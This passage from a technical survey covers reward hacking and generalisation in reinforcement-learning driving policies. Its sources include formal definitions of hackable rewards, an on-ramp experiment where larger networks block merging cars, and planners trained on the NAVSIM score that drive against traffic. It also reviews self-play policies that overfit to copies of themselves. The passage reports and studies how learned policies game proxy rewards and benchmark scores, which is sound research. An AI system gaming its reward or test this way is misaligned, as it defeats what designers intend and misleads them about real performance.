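A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises in place of what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can go wrong. They compare a true reward and a proxy over some set of policies. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

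J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose the true reward gives 1 for completing the left turn safely and 0.5 for not making anyone brake, while the proxy gives only the 1 for the turn. If every policy either always or never does each of these things, there are four possible policies. Without discounting, their true returns are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and their proxy returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The proxy ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it never reverses their order, so the rewards are unhackable.

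The proxy can rank a worse driver higher when policies succeed only some of the time. A policy that completes 90% of its turns and never makes anyone brake has a true return of 1.4 and a proxy return of 0.9. A policy that completes 95% and always makes someone brake gets 0.95 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy return because the proxy includes its small gain in completed turns but omits the larger loss from making others brake.

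Skalse and colleagues proved that such a reversal is almost unavoidable. If the set includes every policy, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help. Useful exceptions exist only for other restricted sets, such as any finite set.

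A reward that reduces a full description of good driving to three indicators therefore cannot guarantee that more reward never means worse driving. An engineered reward with twenty terms cannot guarantee this either unless it ranks every policy correctly, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer minimal or engineered rewards.

The result from Skalse and colleagues doesn't show how likely reward hacking is. Rewards count as hackable even if the only reversals in how they rank policies involve policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, whereas positions and speeds on a road vary continuously.

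### The blocked on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how often reward hacking occurs and what makes it worse. In their traffic tasks, a policy controlled a few self-driving cars among cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), either where an on-ramp joined a motorway or where the road narrowed. The true reward penalised long commutes and unnecessary acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained policies on four flawed versions of this reward, using neural networks of different sizes.

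| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Effect of larger networks on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No drop |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weight | Sudden drop |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Different measure | Sudden drop |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Sudden drop |

When the proxy reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. The far more numerous motorway cars no longer had to make room, so average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp were stuck.

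The switch came abruptly at a certain network size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it. Letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in all, including some for insulin dosing, pandemic rules and a video game. Five lowered the true reward, and four of those did so suddenly. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task.

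The traffic result is limited evidence about ordinary driving agents because the policy's job was to manage traffic. A car rewarded for reaching its own destination would have no reason to park on a ramp. The "larger" networks were also larger only in comparison with the trusted network, which for the average-speed task had a single hidden layer of four units. Driving policies today are far bigger, so the experiment doesn't show at what size their behaviour might change.

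Later work confirmed the failure and found ways to prevent it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) repeated the on-ramp task with average speed as the proxy reward. The true return, in thousands, was −2.28 for a policy modelled on human driving, −57.38 for policies trained on speed alone, and −0.93 for policies trained on the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed a less strict definition than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under their definition, a proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return lower than the base policy's. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between speed and the true reward in their trained policies, but Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. A designer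 who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

This definition leads to a remedy, which is to penalise the policy for entering situations that the base policy rarely meets. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here r is the correlation, each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6 to guarantee a true gain.

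The best version of this penalty raised the true return on the on-ramp task to −1.15, about half the base policy's loss. However, the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, and a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot measure the true reward.

Another remedy is to correct the proxy reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learned a correction from preferences between trips by the trained policy and trips by a reference policy. The correction mainly lowers the reward where the proxy set it too high. On the traffic task, the repaired reward produced better policies than the reference, but not clearly better ones than a reward learned entirely from such preferences. The preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, so the method still needs to be tested with human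 judges.

### When the reward is right but the learned goal is wrong

A policy can also drive badly under a reward that correctly describes the task. Suppose that in every training scene, a car in the left-turn lane has a goal to the left. One policy might learn to head for its goal and another to turn left from that lane, and both would earn full reward during training. If a test puts the goal straight ahead, the policy that learned to turn left will turn competently but miss its goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

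The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often missed it and continued to the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced this result and found that modest variety in coin placement during training can prevent it. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also coped with coins elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by practising in the changed levels without any reward there.

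Scoring the bad drive with the training reward can show whether the reward is wrong or the policy learned the wrong goal. If the score is high, the designer has to change the reward. If the score is low, the reward is correct for that drive, and more varied training is a better remedy than changing the reward.

By this test, the cars in the 2025 experiment that failed to turn round for goals behind them were not hacking their reward, since they missed the reward for arriving. They may have learned to follow the road instead of seeking the goal, or they may have lacked the skill to make a U-turn.

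### Training on the benchmark's own score

The clearest recent evidence from driving comes from planners that researchers trained to maximize a test score. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a planner receives one moment from a recorded drive and produces a four-second plan. A simulated controller then follows the plan while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. NAVSIM's PDM score multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2).

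Zhu and colleagues compared five pairs of published planners. The earlier version in each pair learned by imitating human driving, and the later one was also trained with reinforcement learning, usually on the PDM score or a close variant. All values in the table are out of 100 except wobble, which is the total change in how sharply the planned path bends, in radians.

| Planner | PDM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Wobble |
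|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Four of the five planners scored higher but got worse on the other three measures, although Qwen-Drive's decline on direction is too small to be sure of. NoRD, the fifth, improved on all four measures. It started from a much lower score, and it chooses its plans from a fixed set based on human driving, which may have kept it from learning strange plans.

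*ReCogDrive* (2025) presents its gain of 2.8 points as evidence of safer driving. The smaller version's score for staying on the road partly supports this, rising from 83 to 91 on a set of harder scenes. But the overall score did not improve on a newer NAVSIM test that also measures direction, lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans (27.8 before and 27.0 after). In that test's original scenes, the consistency score fell from 76 to 33.

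The PDM score allows these losses because it gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything the score measures, but one plan in each pair included an average of 8.8 metres of driving against the traffic. The average difference in score was 0.002 points out of 100. The score does give weight to comfort, but only 0.14% of plans failed the comfort threshold, so a smoother plan almost never scored higher.

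The simulated controller also smooths rough plans before scoring. In the smaller ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but in the simulated car it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. A passenger would feel the smaller change, so some of the roughness may be harmless with this controller.

Reinforcement learning could raise or lower a planner's score depending on how the simulator carried out its plans. Zhu and colleagues let the planners drive for four seconds in a simulator, with a new plan every half second. When a controller carried out the plans, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 70 to 83. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly along each plan, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 79 to 40, and the number of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 26 to 111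 out of 288. Both ReCogDrive planners showed the same reversal, while NoRD improved in both settings.

Qwen-Drive's plans help explain the result. In an earlier set of runs that followed the plans exactly, 83% of the plans included slowing down, but the next plan typically set a higher speed before the slowdown took effect. At our left turn, a car like this could make a new plan to brake for the oncoming car every half second and never brake. The result shows that these planners' improvement depends on how the car follows the plan. It does not show that they would fail on a road, because real cars have controllers.

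A planner trained on a score can also overfit to the scenes in its training set. Lu and colleagues trained several planners on Waymo's rater feedback score, using 338 recorded sequences and holding back 100. One of them, Curious-VLA, gained 1.33 points across all 438 sequences but only 0.15 on the 100 held back. Lu and colleagues' own planner gained 0.52 on the held-back sequences.

Such scores can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that the PDM score ranked eight planners much as a closed-loop CARLA benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight planners is a small sample, and a score can rank different planners well without rewarding the right changes within one of them. But optimising the score can help in closed-loop driving. *DriveTTO* (2026) searches for plans with a high predicted score while the car is driving, which raised an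 existing planner's score in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings, from 34.0 to 38.1.

A planner can also score well and drive badly for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading planners on ordinary turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of them had NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. But when all six planners had to drive turns themselves, they completed only 36% on average.

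NAVSIM tests planners at or near positions that a human driver reached, so it rarely shows what they do after their own mistakes. When Gao and colleagues corrected each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, about half of the failed turns they tested succeeded. This suggests that many of the turns failed because of small steering errors that the planners didn't correct inside the junction.

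## Do policies trained against copies of themselves cope with other traffic?

The policy from the 2025 self-play experiment collided in only 0.44% of cases on unseen scenes, but copies of it drove all the other cars. Other drivers on a real road did not learn to drive with this policy and may expect different behaviour.

### Why copies can settle on rules that nobody else follows

Suppose copies of one policy drive both cars at our left turn. Whichever car goes first arrives after six seconds and the other after ten. With a goal reward of 1 and the usual discounting, the returns are:

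| | Oncoming car goes | Oncoming car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Turning car goes** | Collision | Turning car 0.55, oncoming car 0.37 |
| **Turning car waits** | Turning car 0.37, oncoming car 0.55 | Neither arrives |

The returns add up to 0.92 whichever car goes first, so the reward does not favour the rule that human drivers use. The copies only have to settle on the same rule. If they settle on letting the turning car go first, the policy will also turn in front of a human driver who expects it to wait.

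Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain why this problem doesn't arise in Go. When two players' interests are directly opposed, no opponent can exploit a strategy that has fully converged in self-play. But drivers mostly want the same thing, to get past each other safely, and a strategy that works perfectly with one partner can fail with another.

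They demonstrated this with ten agents on a grid, which earned 1 for each goal they reached and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent earned high rewards among its training partners and lower ones when it joined nine agents from a group that used the other side. (The researchers also raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, much as Knox and colleagues later suggested, because otherwise the agents could learn never to move.)

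*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an even simpler example. Two robots that meet head-on can avoid each other if both swerve left or both swerve right, but robots from separate training runs may have learned different sides, so they crash half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, found the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Both papers use "zero-shot coordination" to mean working with unfamiliar partners.

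There is less evidence of private conventions in realistic driving simulators. Vinitsky and colleagues tested for them in Nocturne by filling scenes with cars from two training runs, half from each. Across five runs, the mixed groups showed no clear coordination problem. But these policies collided about 20% of the time even with their own copies, and the researchers warn that conventions may emerge only in more capable agents. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also found that policies from five runs drove about as well with each other as with their own copies. All five started from the same kind of imitation of human drivers and stayed close to it, which probably gave them shared habits.

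Self-play has another weakness that doesn't depend on arbitrary rules. If every copy gives way when another car pushes in, the policy never meets a driver who won't. Policies from separate runs could all have this gap, in which case mixing them would not reveal it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason its policies did worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks.

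### How BehaviorBench works

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test driving policies among cars that behave differently from those in training. The tested policy drives one car, and a separate traffic model drives the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark runs inside PufferDrive, where a test scene takes 1.8 seconds on one processor core, compared with 27 seconds in nuPlan.

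It has two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo validation data. The researchers drew the Random set uniformly. For the Interactive set, they gave every scene a score and took the highest:

S = λ · Σ wᵢ · min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ measures difficulty, τᵢ is the value at which it stops adding to the score, and wᵢ is its weight. The largest weight, 0.30, goes to the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the tested car's path, capped at four. Time spent within three seconds of a collision has a weight of 0.20. The remaining weight is split among braking and steering near others, traffic density and distance to the goal. The multiplier λ is 1 if the route needs a turn or a lane change and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the set strongly favours scenes like our left turn.

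The eight traffic settings are:

- **IDM:** cars that follow their lane and react to whatever is ahead.
- **Self-play:** cars driven by a policy trained with the three-indicator reward.
- **SMART:** a model that imitates recorded drivers and reacts to other cars.
- **Replay:** cars that repeat their recorded paths.
- **Aggressive, normal and cautious:** three styles of a single self-play policy that takes its reward weights as an input. The aggressive style has a speed limit of 45 metres per second and a low collision penalty. The cautious style has a limit of 10 and tries to stay at least eight seconds from a collision.
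- **Mixed:** all three styles in the same scene.

Runs that miss the goal, leave the road or cause a collision score zero, and the rest earn points for lane alignment, lane centring and comfort. Alignment is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction. The centring score falls to zero when the car averages 2 metres from the lane's centre. Comfort depends on how often the car exceeds limits on acceleration (3 metres per second squared, forwards or sideways) and jerk (5 metres per second cubed).

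### The three-indicator policy in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues trained three policies with the three-indicator reward for 100 billion steps each. Each policy took about 20 hours to train on eight GPUs. The table gives their average score on the Interactive set. The other columns come from a single set of results, whose scores are up to 3 points above those averages. The last column, calculated here from the published rates, covers runs that timed out or ended in a collision that was not the policy's fault.

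| Other cars | Score | Goals reached | At-fault collisions | Timed out or not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| SMART | 47.2 | 81.5% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 79.3% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| IDM | 45.1 | 80.2% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Normal | 42.6 | 73.7% | 5.0% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 42.6 | 73.3% | 5.0% | 20.4% |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 69.6% | 5.1% | 23.0% |
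| Replay | 37.1 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 14.3% |

The policy did far better among copies of itself than in other traffic. It caused about eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as it did among copies, and about 40 times as many among replayed cars. The pattern is the same on the Random set, but the drops are smaller, from 64.6 among self-play cars to 58.1 among IDM cars and 53.4 among replayed cars.

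Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. The policy's score drops in other traffic mainly because fewer runs succeed. The comfort and lane terms in the score, which the three-indicator reward leaves out, explain little of the drop. They keep the score low in all traffic, since even among copies of itself the policy gets only about 63 points per successful run. In other traffic it gets nearly as many, between 58 and 63.

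At-fault collisions account for only part of the drop in goals reached. Among IDM cars, the policy reaches 16.7 percentage points fewer goals than among copies of itself, but its at-fault collisions rise by only 3.5 points. In most of the other failures, it runs out of time or another car hits it. In replay, at-fault collisions account for about 21 of the 33 points lost.

### Is it overfitting, or is self-play traffic easier?

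The other planners' scores on the Interactive set help answer this. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, does very well on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, and the IDM planner just follows its lane. At-fault collision rates are in brackets.

| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-indicator policy | 59.5 (0.5%) | 45.1 (4.0%) | 37.1 (21.2%) |
| SMART | 33.8 (3.5%) | 28.1 (14.3%) | 38.3 (8.7%) |
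| PDM-Closed | 29.2 (0.9%) | 24.1 (1.7%) | 20.7 (3.1%) |
| IDM planner | 20.6 (1.5%) | 15.1 (1.7%) | 12.2 (3.6%) |

All four planners score higher among self-play cars than among IDM cars, even the IDM planner, which follows the same driving model as the IDM cars. The IDM planner has no training partners to overfit to, yet its score drops 27% when the traffic changes from self-play to IDM, compared with 24% for the three-indicator policy. Self-play cars therefore seem easier to drive among in general, perhaps because they get out of the way.

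The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting. The rule-based planners cause at most twice as many collisions among IDM cars as among self-play cars, while the three-indicator policy causes eight times as many. But this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule-based planners spend much of their time waiting and rarely crash in a junction they rarely enter. PDM-Closed, for example, reaches only 25% of its goals among IDM cars. SMART's collision rate also quadruples with IDM cars, although it learned from recordings instead of self-play.

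Despite its losses, the three-indicator self-play policy beats the other three planners in seven of the eight traffic settings. In the eighth, replay, SMART leads by about a point, which is less than the variation between training runs. There is still good reason to choose the self-play policy over the other three for busy junctions.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, provide more evidence that some traffic is simply harder. They tested a self-play policy that takes its reward weights as an input, with those weights set to the normal style. It scored 60.6 among cars driven by the same network in the same style, 66.8 among cars trained with the three-indicator reward, and 68.5 among aggressive copies. Among cautious copies it scored only 49.4, about the same as among IDM cars. It had trained among drivers with a wide range of reward weights, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain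 the low score. Cautious cars are slow, and a car stuck behind them misses its deadline.

Overfitting to training traffic also occurs without self-play. In *Waymax* (2023), a policy trained among IDM cars collided in 6.5% of tests with IDM cars and 25.2% of tests with replayed cars. A policy trained among replayed cars collided in 4.9% of tests with IDM cars, a lower rate than the policy trained among them. The researchers suggest that the IDM-trained policy had learned to exploit cars that were too easy to deal with.

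### What replay can and cannot show

The 21.2% collision rate in replay in BehaviorBench is hard to interpret because replayed cars cannot brake for a car that turns a little early, whereas a human driver probably would.

Counting only at-fault collisions still penalizes the policy unfairly in some cases. Under BehaviorBench's rules, the tested car is at fault if it closes in on a vehicle within a 60-degree cone ahead of it. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the human driver did, a replayed car may pull out right in front of it, and the resulting collision still counts as the policy's fault.

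Missing traffic lights may add to the problem. PufferDrive doesn't simulate them, but the recorded drivers obeyed them, so the policy can enter a junction on what was a red light and meet replayed cross traffic that had a green. This does no harm among copies, since none of them can see the light and they all learn to negotiate the junction with each other. Scoring junctions with and without signals separately would show how many of the replay collisions come from the missing lights.

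In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report a similar rise in collisions for another self-play policy. Its collision rate was 1.9% among copies of itself on Waymo scenes and 9.6% among replayed cars in nuPlan. Every method they tested had a high collision rate in replay, which they attribute to the traffic not reacting. The maps also changed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar drivers.

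Unlike replayed cars, IDM cars brake for a vehicle in front of them. The eightfold rise in collisions in IDM traffic is therefore better evidence that the policy relies on other drivers to cooperate, even though the rise in replay is larger. But IDM cars aren't realistic drivers either, because they don't slow down for a turning car until it is in their way.

### More training and a richer reward did not close the gap

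To test whether more experience would help, Distelzweig and colleagues saved copies of the policy throughout the 100 billion steps and measured their at-fault collisions on the Interactive set. The collision rate was close to zero at every stage among self-play cars, but it stayed about ten times higher among IDM cars, with no steady improvement.

A policy trained with an engineered reward, which adds terms for comfort, lane keeping, speed and reversing, was put through the same test. This is the most direct evidence on whether a richer reward helps a policy cope with unfamiliar traffic, and the richer reward didn't help. The policy rarely collided with copies of itself, but the gap between self-play and IDM traffic was even larger than with the three-indicator reward.

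The engineered reward also had a base collision penalty of 3 instead of 0.5, so a much stricter penalty did not solve the problem either. In self-play, the reward also shapes the training traffic, so raising the collision penalty makes every copy more careful, and the policy meets even fewer drivers who refuse to give way. That could explain why the gap grew, but nobody has tested it.

The result does not rule out engineered rewards in general, because Distelzweig and colleagues had switched off two terms in this one, the speed limit and the penalty for a short time to collision. Without the time-to-collision penalty, only the collision penalty concerned other vehicles. Terms for comfort and lane position are unlikely to teach a car to keep its distance from a driver who might not brake.

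Their policy with adjustable reward weights had a time-to-collision term, but in its normal style it still caused collisions in 3.7% of runs among IDM cars, only slightly less than the 4.0% for the three-indicator policy. Gigaflow also varied its reward weights but trained on far more driving, and it transferred much better. Distelzweig and colleagues treat it as a possible solution.

### Comfort and realism

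Richer rewards produced more human-like driving. On the Waymo realism score, where human recordings get 0.80, the three styles with adjustable weights scored 0.68 or 0.69 on the Interactive set, and the three-indicator policy scored 0.64. Much of the difference was in speed and acceleration, where the normal style scored 0.31, the three-indicator policy 0.18, and human recordings 0.50.

Realism depends on the weights of the reward terms as well as on their number. The cautious style's low speed limit made it fall behind, so it ended up an average of 14 metres from where the human driver was at the same moment. The average was about 6 metres for both the normal style and the three-indicator policy.

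The difference in comfort is much larger. Among IDM cars, the three-indicator policy scored 28 out of 100 for comfort, which by the benchmark's formula means it broke about two of the three comfort limits at every time step. The normal style had only 0.62 violations in a whole run.

The comfort term may not be the only reason for this, because the two policies also control the car differently. The three-indicator policy picks one of seven accelerations at each step. The jerk limit allows acceleration to change by only 0.5 metres per second squared in a tenth of a second, so switching between them will usually exceed it. The policy with adjustable weights chooses the jerk directly, which makes smooth driving much easier.

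Distelzweig and colleagues also ran the normal style with its comfort weight set to zero, and violations rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per run. The comfort term therefore matters, but 5.12 is still far below the hundred or more that the three-indicator policy would accumulate in a run of five seconds or longer. Most of the difference in comfort probably comes from how the policies control the car.

### Results on nuPlan and interPlan

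Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a three-indicator policy on nuPlan's maps and tested it in nuPlan's simulator with IDM traffic. It scored 67.2 on Val14, far below PDM-Closed's 92.1.

Much of this gap comes from qualities that the reward left out. With nuPlan's weights applied to the average subscores, the policy loses about 10 points to PDM-Closed for driving too close to a collision and about 7 for comfort. It also caused more collisions and spent more time driving in the wrong direction than PDM-Closed, but it covered slightly more of the route.

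Val14 is not a demanding test, since PDM-Closed nearly solves it without being able to change lanes. PDM-Closed generates 15 plans for following its lane at different speeds, predicts that all other traffic will continue at constant velocity, and picks the plan with the best predicted result. Among IDM cars on BehaviorBench's Interactive set, it scores only 24. That score probably understates how well it drives on ordinary roads, because the formula used to select the set's scenarios favours turns and lane changes. On the Random set it scores 64, compared with 58 for the three-indicator policy.

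interPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include accident sites, construction zones, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic. Here the three-indicator policy scored 42.1 and PDM-Closed 41.7. Distelzweig and colleagues present this as a win for the learned policy, but the test has only 80 scenes, so a single scene can change the score by 1.25 points. The two planners also reached similar scores in very different ways. The learned policy covered 70% of the route and PDM-Closed 45%, but the learned policy got 11 out of 100 for comfort, against 94.

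Self-play policies can do much better on these tests. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan for a policy that learned without human demonstrations. However, the policy trained among cars driven by IDM and PDM-Closed, and its training scenes included construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Neither benchmark tests it in unfamiliar traffic, and Wu and colleagues note that interPlan's scenes resemble ones it had practised. They also used a richer reward and randomised many features of the simulation, so the traffic mix may not be the main reason for the policy's high scores.

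*DriveZero* suggests that adding copies of the policy to already varied training traffic helps little. It compares a policy trained among a mixture of replayed and IDM cars with one whose training traffic also included up to ten vehicles driven by copies of the policy. The second had no consistent advantage on the paper's six nuPlan tests, even with twice as many training updates.

### Combining the policy with a rule-based planner

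Distelzweig and colleagues propose combining the rule-based PDM-Closed, which handles routine driving, with the learned three-indicator policy. At each step, PDM-Closed scores its 15 options. If every option leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress, the three-indicator policy takes over. The planner then simulates that policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chooses the one with the best score.

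On the Interactive set, this hybrid scored 74.0 among self-play cars, 57.1 among IDM cars and 52.4 in replay, each 12 to 15 points higher than the learned policy alone. At-fault collisions fell from 4.0% to 0.8% among IDM cars and from 21.2% to 11.5% in replay.

The hybrid's gain among IDM cars comes from better driving in successful runs. It reached slightly fewer goals than the learned policy alone (76.7% against 80.2%), but its comfort, alignment and centring scores were all 15 to 18 points higher. Part of this gain follows from the hybrid's design, because it uses the benchmark's own scoring formula to choose among the policy's actions. In replay, the hybrid also reached more goals (70.2% against 63.7%).

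It still lost 23% of its score when the traffic changed from self-play to IDM cars, almost the same share as the learned policy alone. Among cautious cars on the Interactive set, it scored 39.1, a point below the learned policy. It beat PDM-Closed by less than 2 points on Val14 and interPlan.

Simulating the policy's actions for more than about a second did not help in busy scenes either; it lowered the hybrid's performance on the Interactive set. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid's assumption that other cars will keep going regardless of what it does, which makes it too cautious. At our left turn, a planner that assumes the oncoming cars will never slow down may wait indefinitely.

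### Can further self-play fix the failures?

Wei and colleagues tried to repair their self-play policy without adding other kinds of drivers. When a car failed in training, they returned to an earlier moment in the scene and had it retry in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They kept a successful retry only if it succeeded again with different random choices and caused no new or earlier crash or road departure for another vehicle. They then trained the policy to drive as it had in those retries when using its normal style.

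This further training took 1 billion steps, 1% of the original training. It raised the average score across the eight traffic settings on the Interactive set from 58.5 to 66.6, while the same amount of ordinary self-play raised it to 58.7. The policy improved by 10.8 points among IDM cars and 7.8 in replay, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

Most of the failures that the new method fixed were timeouts. Before the extra training, 23% of runs timed out and 4% ended in an at-fault collision. The new method fixed 46% of the timeouts, compared with 5% for ordinary self-play. Hesitation had therefore caused many of this policy's failures in unfamiliar traffic, and the policy could learn to be more decisive by training only against copies of itself.

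Switching the original policy's reward weights from normal to aggressive, with no further training, raised its average score to 69.9, a larger gain than the extra training alone produced. However, at-fault collisions rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. With both the extra training and the aggressive weights, the policy scored 73.6 and caused collisions in 1.9% of runs, so the training improved safety as well as decisiveness.

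Marvi and colleagues tried to make the copies more challenging by rewarding half the cars in training for making their neighbours' policy less certain what to do or how well it would turn out. In replayed nuPlan traffic, the collision rate was 9.5%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary self-play. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so it is no evidence that the policy became safer around unfamiliar drivers. Their headline score, which requires reaching the goal without a collision, rose from 98.0% to 99.1%. The two measures must count different things, because the score could not exceed 90.5% if 9.5% of the same runs ended in collisions.

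Lerer and Peysakhovich had more success using recorded actions from the group an agent was about to join. In their grid game, 20 of these actions were enough for the agent to learn which side to drive on.

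## What breaks when the map, the simulator or the vehicle changes?

BehaviorBench changes the other drivers but keeps the simulator and the car's physics the same. Moving to a real road also brings new streets, slightly different rules and a car that responds differently to the same commands. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, gives the most detailed account of the resulting failures. They hope to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of the city, then tested them in CARLA and Waymax with no further training (zero-shot transfer).

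### From Tartu to CARLA and Waymax

The map covers 436 kilometres of lanes, from residential streets to junctions with 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with pedestrians who cross on fixed paths and up to 48 stationary vehicles. The cars drive from waypoint to waypoint, and their reward has eight terms. They earn 0.25 for each waypoint and lose reward for hitting a vehicle or the road edge, or for crossing the stop line at a red light. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position, heading and speed.

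Most of the reward weights vary at random from car to car, and each car receives its own weights as an input, so some drive carefully and others recklessly. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include one. The road-edge weight, which also ranged from 0 to 1, made no difference above 0.25. Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum for the tests.

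They trained two small networks, each for eight to ten days on one GPU. The Deep Sets network condenses each group of objects into a short summary and has a memory. The Transformer compares all the objects with each other but uses only information from the current moment. It is also slower, so it trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets. The table shows their CARLA driving scores, with the share of the route completed in brackets.

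| Test routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The Transformer and Deep Sets policies both scored far below Gigaflow, but the Transformer avoided other vehicles almost as well as Gigaflow did. On Longest6, its vehicle collision rate was 0.10, against 0.08 for Gigaflow and 0.38 for Deep Sets. Compared with Gigaflow, the Transformer left the road about 3.6 times as often and Deep Sets about 17 times as often. The Transformer lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules. On the LAV routes, it drove much further than Deep Sets but scored lower because it ran more red lights. If each red light multiplies the score by 0.7, running three would cut a perfect score of 100 to 34.

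In Waymax, with IDM cars as traffic, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes and Deep Sets in 4.3%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Both also left the road more often. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures. In 32% of them, the car hit the road edge, either because it drove too close or because it turned away so sharply that its rear swung into the edge. In another 20%, a vehicle appeared directly in front of the car or inside it, which is more a fault of the test than of the driving.

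The new maps explain only part of the gap. Gigaflow had an advantage in CARLA because it trained on maps derived from CARLA's, but it also did better in Waymax, where it had no such advantage. Gigaflow's network is also about ten times larger. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their open reproduction matches Gigaflow's benchmark results after training only on CARLA maps. Self-play can therefore transfer much better than it did from Tartu.

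### Red lights, stop signs and tight turns

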